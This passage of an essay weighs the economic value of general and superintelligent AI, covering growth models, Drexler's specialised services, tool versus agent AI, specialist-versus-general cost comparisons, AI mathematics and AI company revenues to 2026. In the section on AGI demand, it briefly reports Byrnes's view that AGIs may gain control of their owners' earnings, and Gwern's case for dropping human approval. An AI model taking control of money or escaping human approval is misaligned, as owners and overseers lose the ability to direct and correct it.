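Several growth models answer the question about 70 billion people directly. Unlike grain, the same idea can serve everyone, so a larger population can have more inventors without each person getting a smaller share of the inventions. Michael Kremer tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The order fits, but there are very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and domesticable animals.

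Ideas get harder to find, however. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues write the growth rate of technology as

g = α × S ÷ A^β

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For the American economy as a whole they put β at about 3.1. To keep growth at the same rate, S has to rise in step with A^β. So if there were permanently ten times as many researchers, technology would first advance much faster and then settle at a level 10^(1/3.1) times as high as it would otherwise have been, which is about 2.1.

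On these figures, a world with ten times the researchers would end up roughly twice as rich per person, before accounting for crowding from the larger population. That is a bigger gain than the "not much better" that George3d6 assumes. Artificial researchers would avoid much of the crowding because they need electricity and chips but no farmland. The tenfold rise in Russell's valuation would require about 1,260 times as much research effort. Humanity can't multiply its scientists by a thousand, but a company that could copy its researchers might, given enough hardware. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work at any given moment, which is generous when many of them are pursuing the same discovery. Nobody has data on anything like a thousandfold increase.

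### Workers who are also customers

The essay treats extra minds purely as extra supply, so more of them must mean a lower price. Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, rejects this in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and inventing things. New people take jobs, but they also spend their wages and start businesses that hire others. Assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to share out is what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Byrnes thinks the value of labour tends to rise with population, if it changes at all, and he gives dense cities as an example.

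The best-known test took place in Miami. About 125,000 Cubans arrived in the United States in 1980, and those who settled in the city increased its workforce by 7 per cent within months. David Card found almost no effect on the wages of less-skilled workers already there. George Borjas later found that wages fell steeply for men who hadn't finished high school, and economists still argue about which group to measure. Whoever is right, Miami didn't run out of work. But a 7 per cent increase is very small compared with the shocks Byrnes has in mind.

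Byrnes adds that manufactured goods get cheaper as producers gain experience (the experience curve). AGIs would get cheaper in the same way, and like human workers, they would find more profitable things to do as their numbers grew, including making more AGIs. Byrnes concludes that the market could never settle on an equilibrium price and that the number of AGIs would grow explosively. He cites humanity's growth from a few thousand people to eight billion as a precedent, and expects AGIs to multiply faster because they don't need a childhood.

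Whether the loop keeps going depends on how fast the cost of building an AGI falls compared with what each one earns. With a typical experience curve, each doubling of production cuts unit cost by about 20 per cent. If each doubling of the number of AGIs cuts earnings per AGI by less than that, building more becomes ever more profitable; if by more, the return shrinks and growth slows. On the fixed farmland in the table above, each doubling of workers cuts a worker's product by 29 per cent. At that rate, the return on building another AGI would halve after about six doublings. If land, power and machinery could all grow along with the AGIs, earnings needn't fall at all.

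A commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar objection, expecting chips and electricity to run short and the slowest input to limit the overall pace. Byrnes replied that the AGIs would design around any shortage, since the human brain is a general intelligence that runs on just sugar, water and oxygen. That shows there is no permanent physical barrier, but not how many years the redesign would take. The commenter also noted that a market can clear at every moment while its price keeps changing, so "no equilibrium" is better read as "no stable price".

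Another commenter asked where the demand would come from, since machines don't watch films or eat out. Byrnes answered that people also spend money on ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does on rockets, and that AGIs could pursue a cure for cancer or a quantum computer because their programmers had told them to. These projects use real resources, so someone must have the money and the desire to pay for them. Immigrants spend their wages as they choose, but an AGI's earnings go to its owner. The extra demand therefore depends on what the owner wants, unless the AGI has gained control of the money, which Byrnes thinks is all too likely.

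### Intelligence above the human level

Most of the evidence so far concerns minds within the human range, and it goes against the claim that more of them would be useless. Superintelligence raises the further question of how much intelligence beyond that range would add. Economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds a worker or machine and changes nothing else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking the same about intelligence and identifying what else limits the result. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The limits he lists for intelligence are the slowness of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

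This is close to George3d6's last premise, yet Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He leads a company that sells AI, but his reasons can be judged on their own. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways of measuring or editing cells, drive much of biology's progress, and that researchers could often have made them years earlier with the resources they had. He also thinks a very capable AI would gradually get around many of the limits, for example by designing better experiments.

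Drug development shows why better judgement can be worth more than faster thinking. If a drug takes four years to design and six to test in patients, a machine that designs it instantly still leaves six years of testing, so the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If a better mind chose candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Scarce tools therefore limit the value of faster thinking, but they can raise the value of better judgement, because every bad choice uses up a slow and expensive test. Even perfect choices, however, would yield only ten times as many drugs from those trials.

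George3d6's example of Planck also suggests a higher value for superintelligence than he means it to show. Other physicists could have replaced Planck within a few years because several were nearly as able, so the example doesn't show that ability is unimportant. Gaining even a few years would be very valuable. If a superintelligence advanced all technology by five years and then did nothing more, and if incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, world output would be about 10 per cent higher from then on, or more than 10 trillion dollars a year.

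The more careful doubts come from philosophy. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, accepts a presumptive case for AGI. A machine that matched people at most tasks could reliably take over dangerous work and drudgery, which might justify some risk in building it. The chapter's author doubts that this reasoning applies to superintelligence.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their lives, and extra abilities can leave an animal worse off because they use energy and bring in more information to sort through. It therefore matters which abilities a superintelligence would have. This is a fair objection to talk of "more intelligence" in general, but a buyer who wants better drug candidates only needs a system that is better at choosing them, and can judge it by the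 results.

The chapter then sets out a dilemma. A system with the greatest possible ability in every respect might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited system would be easier to build, but it might lack the abilities that the problem requires. The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because, as the chapter points out, knowing what to ignore is part of intelligence, so a system with every ability to the highest degree should be good at finding answers quickly. The second half describes a real possibility, but that is no reason to think that the missing ability would usually be the crucial one.

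*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is most persuasive about why problems such as climate change and poverty persist. Part of the reason is that solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A cleverer plan doesn't make them agree, and there may be no plan that is effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone. Children still die of measles decades after scientists developed a cheap vaccine. But sometimes an invention reduces the need for agreement. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s, and many people who care little about the climate now buy them to save money. Superintelligence should be worth most where a better design can make the desired behaviour cheap, and much less where people already know what would work but won't do it or pay for it.

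The chapter concludes that the hope of superintelligence can't justify worsening climate change now to build it. That can be true even if superintelligence would be enormously valuable, because the damage is fairly certain while the benefit may arrive too late or never. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a machine that already designs better drugs wouldn't face that uncertainty.

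## Specialised services instead of one general system

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design, for buyers who want a particular result and don't care what else the system can do. A service, by one definition on LessWrong, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service translates a document and then stops, whereas an open-ended agent keeps pursuing its goals indefinitely.

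Any fixed list of services will leave something out, so one of Drexler's services develops new ones. He assumes that AI will gradually automate every human task, including those involved in AI research and development. Suppose a wine grower wants to detect mildew in photographs of leaves, and no existing service does this. The development service interprets her request, asks how she will use the results, then builds a classifier for this task alone, tests it and improves it as she reports mistakes. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler says that automated service development is itself general intelligence, and that the "C" for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

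If the development service can meet any new demand, a buyer gains little from a single agent that rewrites itself to do everything. Drexler calls the incentives to build one "remarkably small", given the risks. In his account, the services together provide all the general capability people want, and could be worth as much as anything Bostrom or Russell describes.

A bounded task can also require broad knowledge. Drexler thinks the best translation system would know a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because documents mention all of them. So a buyer who wants only one task done can still have good reason to pay for broad knowledge.

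Drexler's account is less convincing when a job needs several services whose decisions affect each other. Someone who wants to open a restaurant needs a lease, a menu, staff and a food licence. The menu affects what kitchen they need, which affects what premises they should lease. Somebody has to notice these connections, and Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services. But a coordinator that accepts almost any goal and works on it for a year is hard to distinguish from a general agent. The restaurant owner might not notice the difference, though the coordinator still has a budget and a deadline, which may matter a lot for safety.

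### Buyers who want the job done

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that buyers will prefer systems that act on their own. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a driver the best routes and leaves her to choose. Gwern answers that people want to get to their destination without driving, not just to get good advice about the route.

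Speed gives buyers another reason to remove human approval, and the reason gets stronger as machines improve. Suppose a machine takes ten hours to prepare a piece of work and a person takes one hour to approve it. Removing the person saves only 9 per cent of the time. If a better machine does its part in six minutes, the whole job takes 66 minutes, and removing the person makes it eleven times faster. Slow drug trials limit the gain from faster drug design in the same way. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law.

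Gwern also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a system that only advises.

Automation with little human oversight can also lead to large losses. In 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Gwern cites this to show how few people a high-speed trading firm can have checking its algorithms. A firm that makes a few large decisions a year has more to lose from a mistake than from an hour's delay. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the change.

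But a trading algorithm acts on its own and does only one thing. Drexler's services can include agents built for particular tasks, so most of this argument is an objection to Karnofsky's advisers, not to specialised agents. It supports a general agent mainly when the buyer can't say in advance what the work will involve, as with "run my company" or "make me money". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The site campaigns against developing superintelligence, so it has a reason to stress this trend, and customers who want a coding agent don't necessarily want one that can do everything.

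### Human specialists and fast learners

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further than Drexler and argue that even people are not generally intelligent. Humans evolved to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for computers. People think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Animals face the same pressure to specialise, since a species with traits for many environments seldom has the best combination for any one of them.

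Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this argument in December 2025. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, with the limited time and memory they actually have, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

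Both sides are probably right, but their disagreement matters little to a buyer, because nearly all possible problems are of no use to anyone. Among the useful ones, the human brain can learn any of the 867 occupations in the official US classification, including some that evolution can't have prepared it for, such as airline pilot and software developer. A surgeon is a specialist by training and could have learned a different occupation instead.

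Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative to AGI called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Many people would call such a system general, and its customers would be paying for its ability to learn many kinds of tasks, just as Drexler's wine grower depends on a development service that can build almost anything. The paper suggests economic value or social agreement as possible standards for what makes a task useful but doesn't settle the question, so it doesn't establish which tasks people would pay to have learned.

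### What "no free lunch" rules out

To show that true generality is out of reach, Goldfeder and colleagues use a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, m is the number of solutions the algorithm has tried, and d is the series of results it got. In words, all algorithms do equally well when one averages over all possible problems and counts each one the same.

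A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a learner sees the first five of eight yes-or-no answers and guesses the other three. Those three can come out in eight ways, and any set of guesses gets an average of 1.5 right across them. So a learner who guesses "yes" because the first five were all "yes" does no better on average than one who tosses a coin.

That average includes an enormous number of worlds in which the past doesn't help predict the future. Real problems share structure. Proteins and bridges obey the same physics, and contracts and recipes use much of the same grammar. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real datasets tend to have simple patterns, which neural networks also favour. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from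 unrelated fields. A general learner can therefore do better than chance on most problems people have.

The theorem isn't an argument for specialised systems either. Averaged over every possible problem, a protein-folding system does no better than random guessing. It does well on proteins because it is suited to them, and the theorem doesn't rule out a broader system that is equally well suited.

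The no free lunch theorem counts somewhat against definitions of intelligence that demand competence at everything computable. It doesn't apply to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as infeasible, because the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

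The argument from a finite energy budget is separate and stronger, but buyers have a finite number of tasks, and some of what is learned for one task carries over to others. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn from scratch, and 8 of those units go on skills that all ten tasks share, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten specialists who each start from scratch need 100 units, while one general learner needs 8 + 10 × 2, or 28. The paper accepts that related tasks can help each other, but points out that training on one can also make a system worse at another (negative transfer). It also notes that some large models already send each input to a specialised part of the network, and it treats this as a concession to specialisation, though the customer still buys one model.

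### How many tasks it takes to pay for generality

Suppose a general model costs 1,000 million dollars to build, and users can simply describe each new task to it. A specialist costs 5 million to build. The general model is larger, so each use costs 3 cents, against 1 cent for a specialist. People use the system 100 million times for each task, and the results are equally good. The totals, in millions of dollars, are then:

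| Number of tasks | One general model | A specialist for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,300 | 600 |
| 333 | 1,999 | 1,998 |
| 334 | 2,002 | 2,004 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The general model becomes cheaper at the 334th task. In symbols, the two cost the same when the number of tasks is

N = G ÷ (S − q × d)

where G is the cost of building the general model, S the cost of building one specialist, q the number of uses per task and d the extra cost of each use of the general model. Here that is 1,000 ÷ (5 − 2), or about 333.

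The result depends heavily on q, the number of uses per task. A specialist costs 5 million dollars to build but saves 2 cents per use, so above 250 million uses per task specialists are cheaper, however many tasks there are. Translation between English and Spanish is in this range. For a task that people need only 1,000 times, a specialist costs about 5,000 dollars per use, while a general model that has already been built costs 3 cents. Deciphering the abbreviations in a great-grandfather's shipping ledger is a task of this kind, and nobody will build a system just for that.

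Unforeseen tasks are a harder case. Suppose 10,000 tasks might come up, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so and each involving a million uses. Building every specialist in advance would cost 50 billion dollars, and about 9,900 of them would go unused. Waiting to build the 100 or so that are needed would cost about 500 million, half the price of the general model. So unpredictability alone doesn't justify the general model. It would also have to save time worth about 5 million dollars for each task that arises. A few months could easily be worth that in a new epidemic, but might not be for a new kind of tax form.

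Drexler could reply that an automated development service would make specialists far cheaper and faster to build. If each specialist cost 1,000 dollars and took an hour to build, most of the general system's advantage would disappear. But somebody would first have to pay to build the development service, and that cost would replace the 1,000 million in the example.

Developers already make many specialised models by giving a general model some extra training. If that training costs 50,000 dollars and each use brings a net benefit of two cents, the specialised model pays for itself after 2.5 million uses. Because these models are built from general ones, more demand for them can also increase demand for general models.

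### Specialists against general models

The example assumes equal quality, which is the point in dispute. Finance provided an early test in 2023, when Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT about 43. Much smaller models trained for a single job, such as classifying headlines, still beat GPT-4 at that job.

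In medicine, a general model also outscored a specialised one. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, answered 86.5 per cent of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam correctly. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 90.2 per cent with better prompting and no extra medical training.

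These comparisons set a specialist model beside a general one that cost far more to train, so they mix the effect of breadth with that of size. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Daniel Jeong and colleagues removed most of that problem by comparing medical language models with the general models they were made from. When both were given a few worked examples, the medical version was better in 12.1 per cent of cases, worse in 38.2 per cent, and statistically tied in the rest. All of these models are now obsolete, and answering exam questions is a poor proxy for treating patients. Still, extra training on medical text seems to have added surprisingly little to models already trained on a wide range of text.

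AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, is a much better case for specialisation, and Goldfeder and colleagues make it their leading example. Its builders designed the network around the geometry of proteins and trained it on known structures. In a 2020 contest it reached a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every rival. Specialised systems seem to do best when the data look unlike ordinary language and somebody can check the answer. But a general system can be useful to a biologist without matching AlphaFold, because it can run AlphaFold for her and help her decide what to do with the result.

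Some recent work argues for small models because they cost less to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia say that a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. After looking at three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the agents' calls to large ones, but they didn't test this by making the replacement.

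*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes an extreme case of specialisation. Its model, with only 7 million parameters, solved 45 per cent of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-1, more than some general models thousands of times its size. It had trained on puzzles of that kind and couldn't write a sentence. General models have since scored much higher.

A buyer who can use both kinds needs a way to choose between them, such as a router, which sends each query to one of several models. Yiqun Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond GPT-5* (2025), built a router over eight leading models and tested it on six benchmarks. At its best it was 7 per cent more accurate on average than the strongest single model, and at equal accuracy it cost 27 per cent less. *ToolOrchestra* (2025), also from Nvidia, describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to call on tools and other models,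 including GPT-5. It scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at well under half the cost of GPT-5, which scored 35.1 per cent.

Routers may do less well outside their builders' own tests. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared many routers on the same 21 datasets and 33 models. The models had different strengths, so a perfect router would have improved results a lot. But several routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline, mostly because they failed to choose a model with the right answer when only a few had it. A router needs some general understanding to recognise what a question requires.

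Routing threatens the sellers of general models less than the savings suggest. If a router sends 60 per cent of calls to a model at a twentieth of the price, the bill falls from 100 to 43, and the general model's seller still receives 40 of that. The seller loses the easy work, as in the cost example, but keeps the work for which nobody has a cheap substitute.

### Superhuman mathematics and the size of its market

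Machines may far exceed people in mathematics before they do so in any other large field. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that this is mainly because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Developers have needed relatively little research to build superhuman systems where such checking was available, as in board games.

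The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a system would earn much. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a November 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold their advice to the world. He argued that the country wouldn't get rich, because world demand for mathematical consulting is far too small to support a nation and mathematics does too little to raise productivity in other jobs.

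He gives no figures, but American data support his claim. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only two or three thousand people employed as mathematicians, excluding university teachers, and their typical pay is a little over 100,000 dollars a year. A machine that did all their work for free would save employers well under half a billion dollars a year, which is less than 0.002 per cent of an economy of about 30 trillion dollars.

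On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If every attempt took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 problems. Even 32 hours is very little for a problem that specialists may have worked on for years.

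The manuscripts varied in quality, and OpenAI withdrew three for errors within a day. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics.

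If 58 per cent of the 372 main results lack a Lean proof, people would have to check about 216, which would take one mathematician more than eight years at two weeks each. A reader of Hanson's blog asked how long mathematicians would need to evaluate even a tenth of thousands of important AI results. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a proof nobody can follow. Making AI better at finding proofs would lengthen the queue of results to check, but making it better at explaining them might shorten it.

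OpenAI released the manuscripts under an open-source licence rather than selling them, as International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the release doesn't show what customers would have paid. The company had reasons to spend money on mathematics other than selling the results. In September it had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe how fluids move and carries a prize of 1 million dollars. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas and spent about 15 million dollars on computing, according to Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the figure is roughly right, the prize can't have been the motive. A company that sells models gains a lot from showing investors and customers what they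 can do, and an advisory panel of mathematicians had already urged AI companies not to turn results into marketing, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Mathematics can be valuable even if the market for mathematicians is small, because anyone can use a published theorem without paying. The encryption that protects online payments relies on number theory that Pierre de Fermat and Euler worked out centuries earlier, and banks use it for free. Hanson's claim about revenue is well supported, but his claim about productivity in other jobs is harder to judge because the benefit can come much later and in an unexpected field.

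Two claims that OpenAI made later in October show how much the benefit can vary. One was that it had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, says the hypothesis has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof holds up, faster algorithms must exist, although they could still be far too slow to use. The other claim was that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Many physicists have little use for that result, because the theory already predicts what they measure.

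Mathematical skill could also have economic value if a machine that has it can do other jobs. Hanson observes that people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well, so a country could reasonably use algebra marks to select its doctors and generals. But learning mathematics may not be what makes them good learners. A student who is quick at algebra would probably have learned law quickly too, but studying more algebra won't teach her law. Hanson thinks it likely that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, and few general tricks that a machine could learn from mathematics. He therefore expects that even an explosive improvement in AI mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

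Noah Smith, another economist, writes on his blog Noahpinion that Terence Tao seems superhuman when you talk to him about mathematics, but not when you talk to him about everyday subjects.

If a machine's skill at mathematics transferred even slightly to other work, the transfer would be worth far more than the mathematics itself. Suppose the world spends 5 billion dollars a year on mathematical research. A machine that did all of it for free would save that 5 billion. If its skill also made the rest of the economy 1 per cent more productive, it would add more than a trillion dollars a year, over 200 times as much.

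In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues looked directly for transfer in more than 20 openly available models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. It often got worse at other tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but improved at them when it learned by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer. The experiment involved models much weaker than OpenAI's, and the other tasks were mostly tests that a computer could mark. The results still suggest that transfer depends partly on how developers train a model, which Hanson's comparison with human brains leaves out.

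## What buyers of general-purpose AI models have paid for, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has sold a general superintelligence, so no sales figures show what buyers would pay for one. The nearest product is the general-purpose language model, which a company builds once and sells to programmers, lawyers and students.

Sales of these models are still an imperfect test of demand for generality, partly because the models can't yet do most of what Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. A customer who uses a model only to write code may not care that it can also answer chemistry questions. Chip shortages also distort the figures, because a seller's revenue then depends partly on how many chips it has. In December 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had "always been in a compute deficit", as Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*.

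Prices may also be too low to last. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about twice what it took in. Part of that spending went to developing future models. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. Its sales are much better evidence of demand than OpenAI's because they covered nearly all of its costs, including research.

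### Revenue and users

OpenAI had almost no sales when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. A month later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024. It took in about $3.7 billion that year, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025).

Most of the figures published since then are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI declined to comment on its method (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

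The companies announced many of the figures in the table below. Anthropic (2025) gave its run rate for the beginning of 2025 and for that August, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) quotes the company's statement for the end of 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's year-end figures in January 2026. Journalists got other figures from unnamed sources, including Bloomberg's number for March 2026, which Small (2026) repeats in *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*. The May 2026 figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

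| Date | OpenAI run rate (billions of dollars) | Anthropic run rate (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 (company) | |
| End of 2024 | 6 (company) | about 1 (company) |
| May 2025 | | 3 (unnamed sources) |
| August 2025 | | over 5 (company) |
| End of 2025 | over 20 (company) | about 9 (company) |
| March 2026 | | over 19 (unnamed sources) |
| April 2026 | | over 30 (company) |
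| Late May 2026 | | 47 (analyst firm) |
| End of September 2026 | close to 50 (company); nearly 70 (unnamed sources) | about 71 (Ehsan's calculation) |
| End of October 2026 | | about 81 (company filing) |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 (unnamed sources) | |

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances for a September figure of nearly $70 billion, but Friar later said it was close to $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower figure partly to different accounting, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI lost $20 billion of business.

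The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic includes everything the customer pays, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of these sales, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about $351 million in fees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Subtracting those fees would lower Anthropic's revenue for the year by about 8 per cent. The choice of accounting method could affect OpenAI's figures much more, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

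Revenue under standard accounting rules is more reliable than a run rate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic's revenue by that measure was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Few products have grown so fast from a similar size, which is hard to reconcile with George3d6's view that more general intelligence would be close to worthless.

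Altman said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 about 100 million people were paying for it, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, according to the investor presentation that PYMNTS describes. Those figures imply almost 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Code, office work and conversation

Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue rose above half in that quarter, Blake reports. All other revenue, including advertising, therefore came to less than $5 billion, or under $17 a month per paying customer and about $1.40 a month per weekly user.

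The service is probably worth far more than that to the people who use it. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was 98 dollars. For 82 million users, that comes to about 97 billion dollars a year. The estimate is rough, because people aren't very good at pricing something they get free and many could have switched to a search engine. But even a fifth of it would have been more than American consumers paid for AI at the time.

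Consumers use ChatGPT mostly to get practical advice, look things up and write. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, classified messages from consumer accounts and found that these three uses made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while programming made up 4.2 per cent. By June 2025 about 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

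Businesses, by contrast, have spent heavily on coding. About 3.8 billion dollars of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by use, most of them companies, and 789 million came from subscriptions. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 put 44 per cent of the traffic from customers' own software in a category that is largely coding. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent 7.3 billion dollars in 2025 on AI applications for particular departments, 4 billion of it on coding. The remaining 3.3 billion went to marketing, customer service, personnel and all other office work.

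Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had a revenue run rate of just over 200 million dollars in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By December it had passed 1 billion, according to a company statement reported in vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). This was about a ninth of Anthropic's total, but coding's full share was larger because rival coding tools such as Cursor also paid to use Anthropic's models.

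This pattern partly supports the view that buyers want particular results, since companies chose general models mainly for coding, where results are easy to test. But coding draws on unusually broad knowledge. A programmer working on hospital software needs a model that understands prescriptions and billing as well as Python, and customers mostly bought general models for this work rather than models trained only on code.

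The investment firm Air Street Capital argued in Air Street Press' *Alchemy doesn't scale* that a highly capable general model would be overpriced for most businesses. It compared such a model to a Ferrari, which few people in a crowded city buy, even if they can afford one, because they would never use its full speed. The comparison fits a company that wants to sort invoices. It fits less well where one model serves many users, since a company can send it a hard question only when it has one and pay for that question alone.

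### Whether buyers want more intelligence

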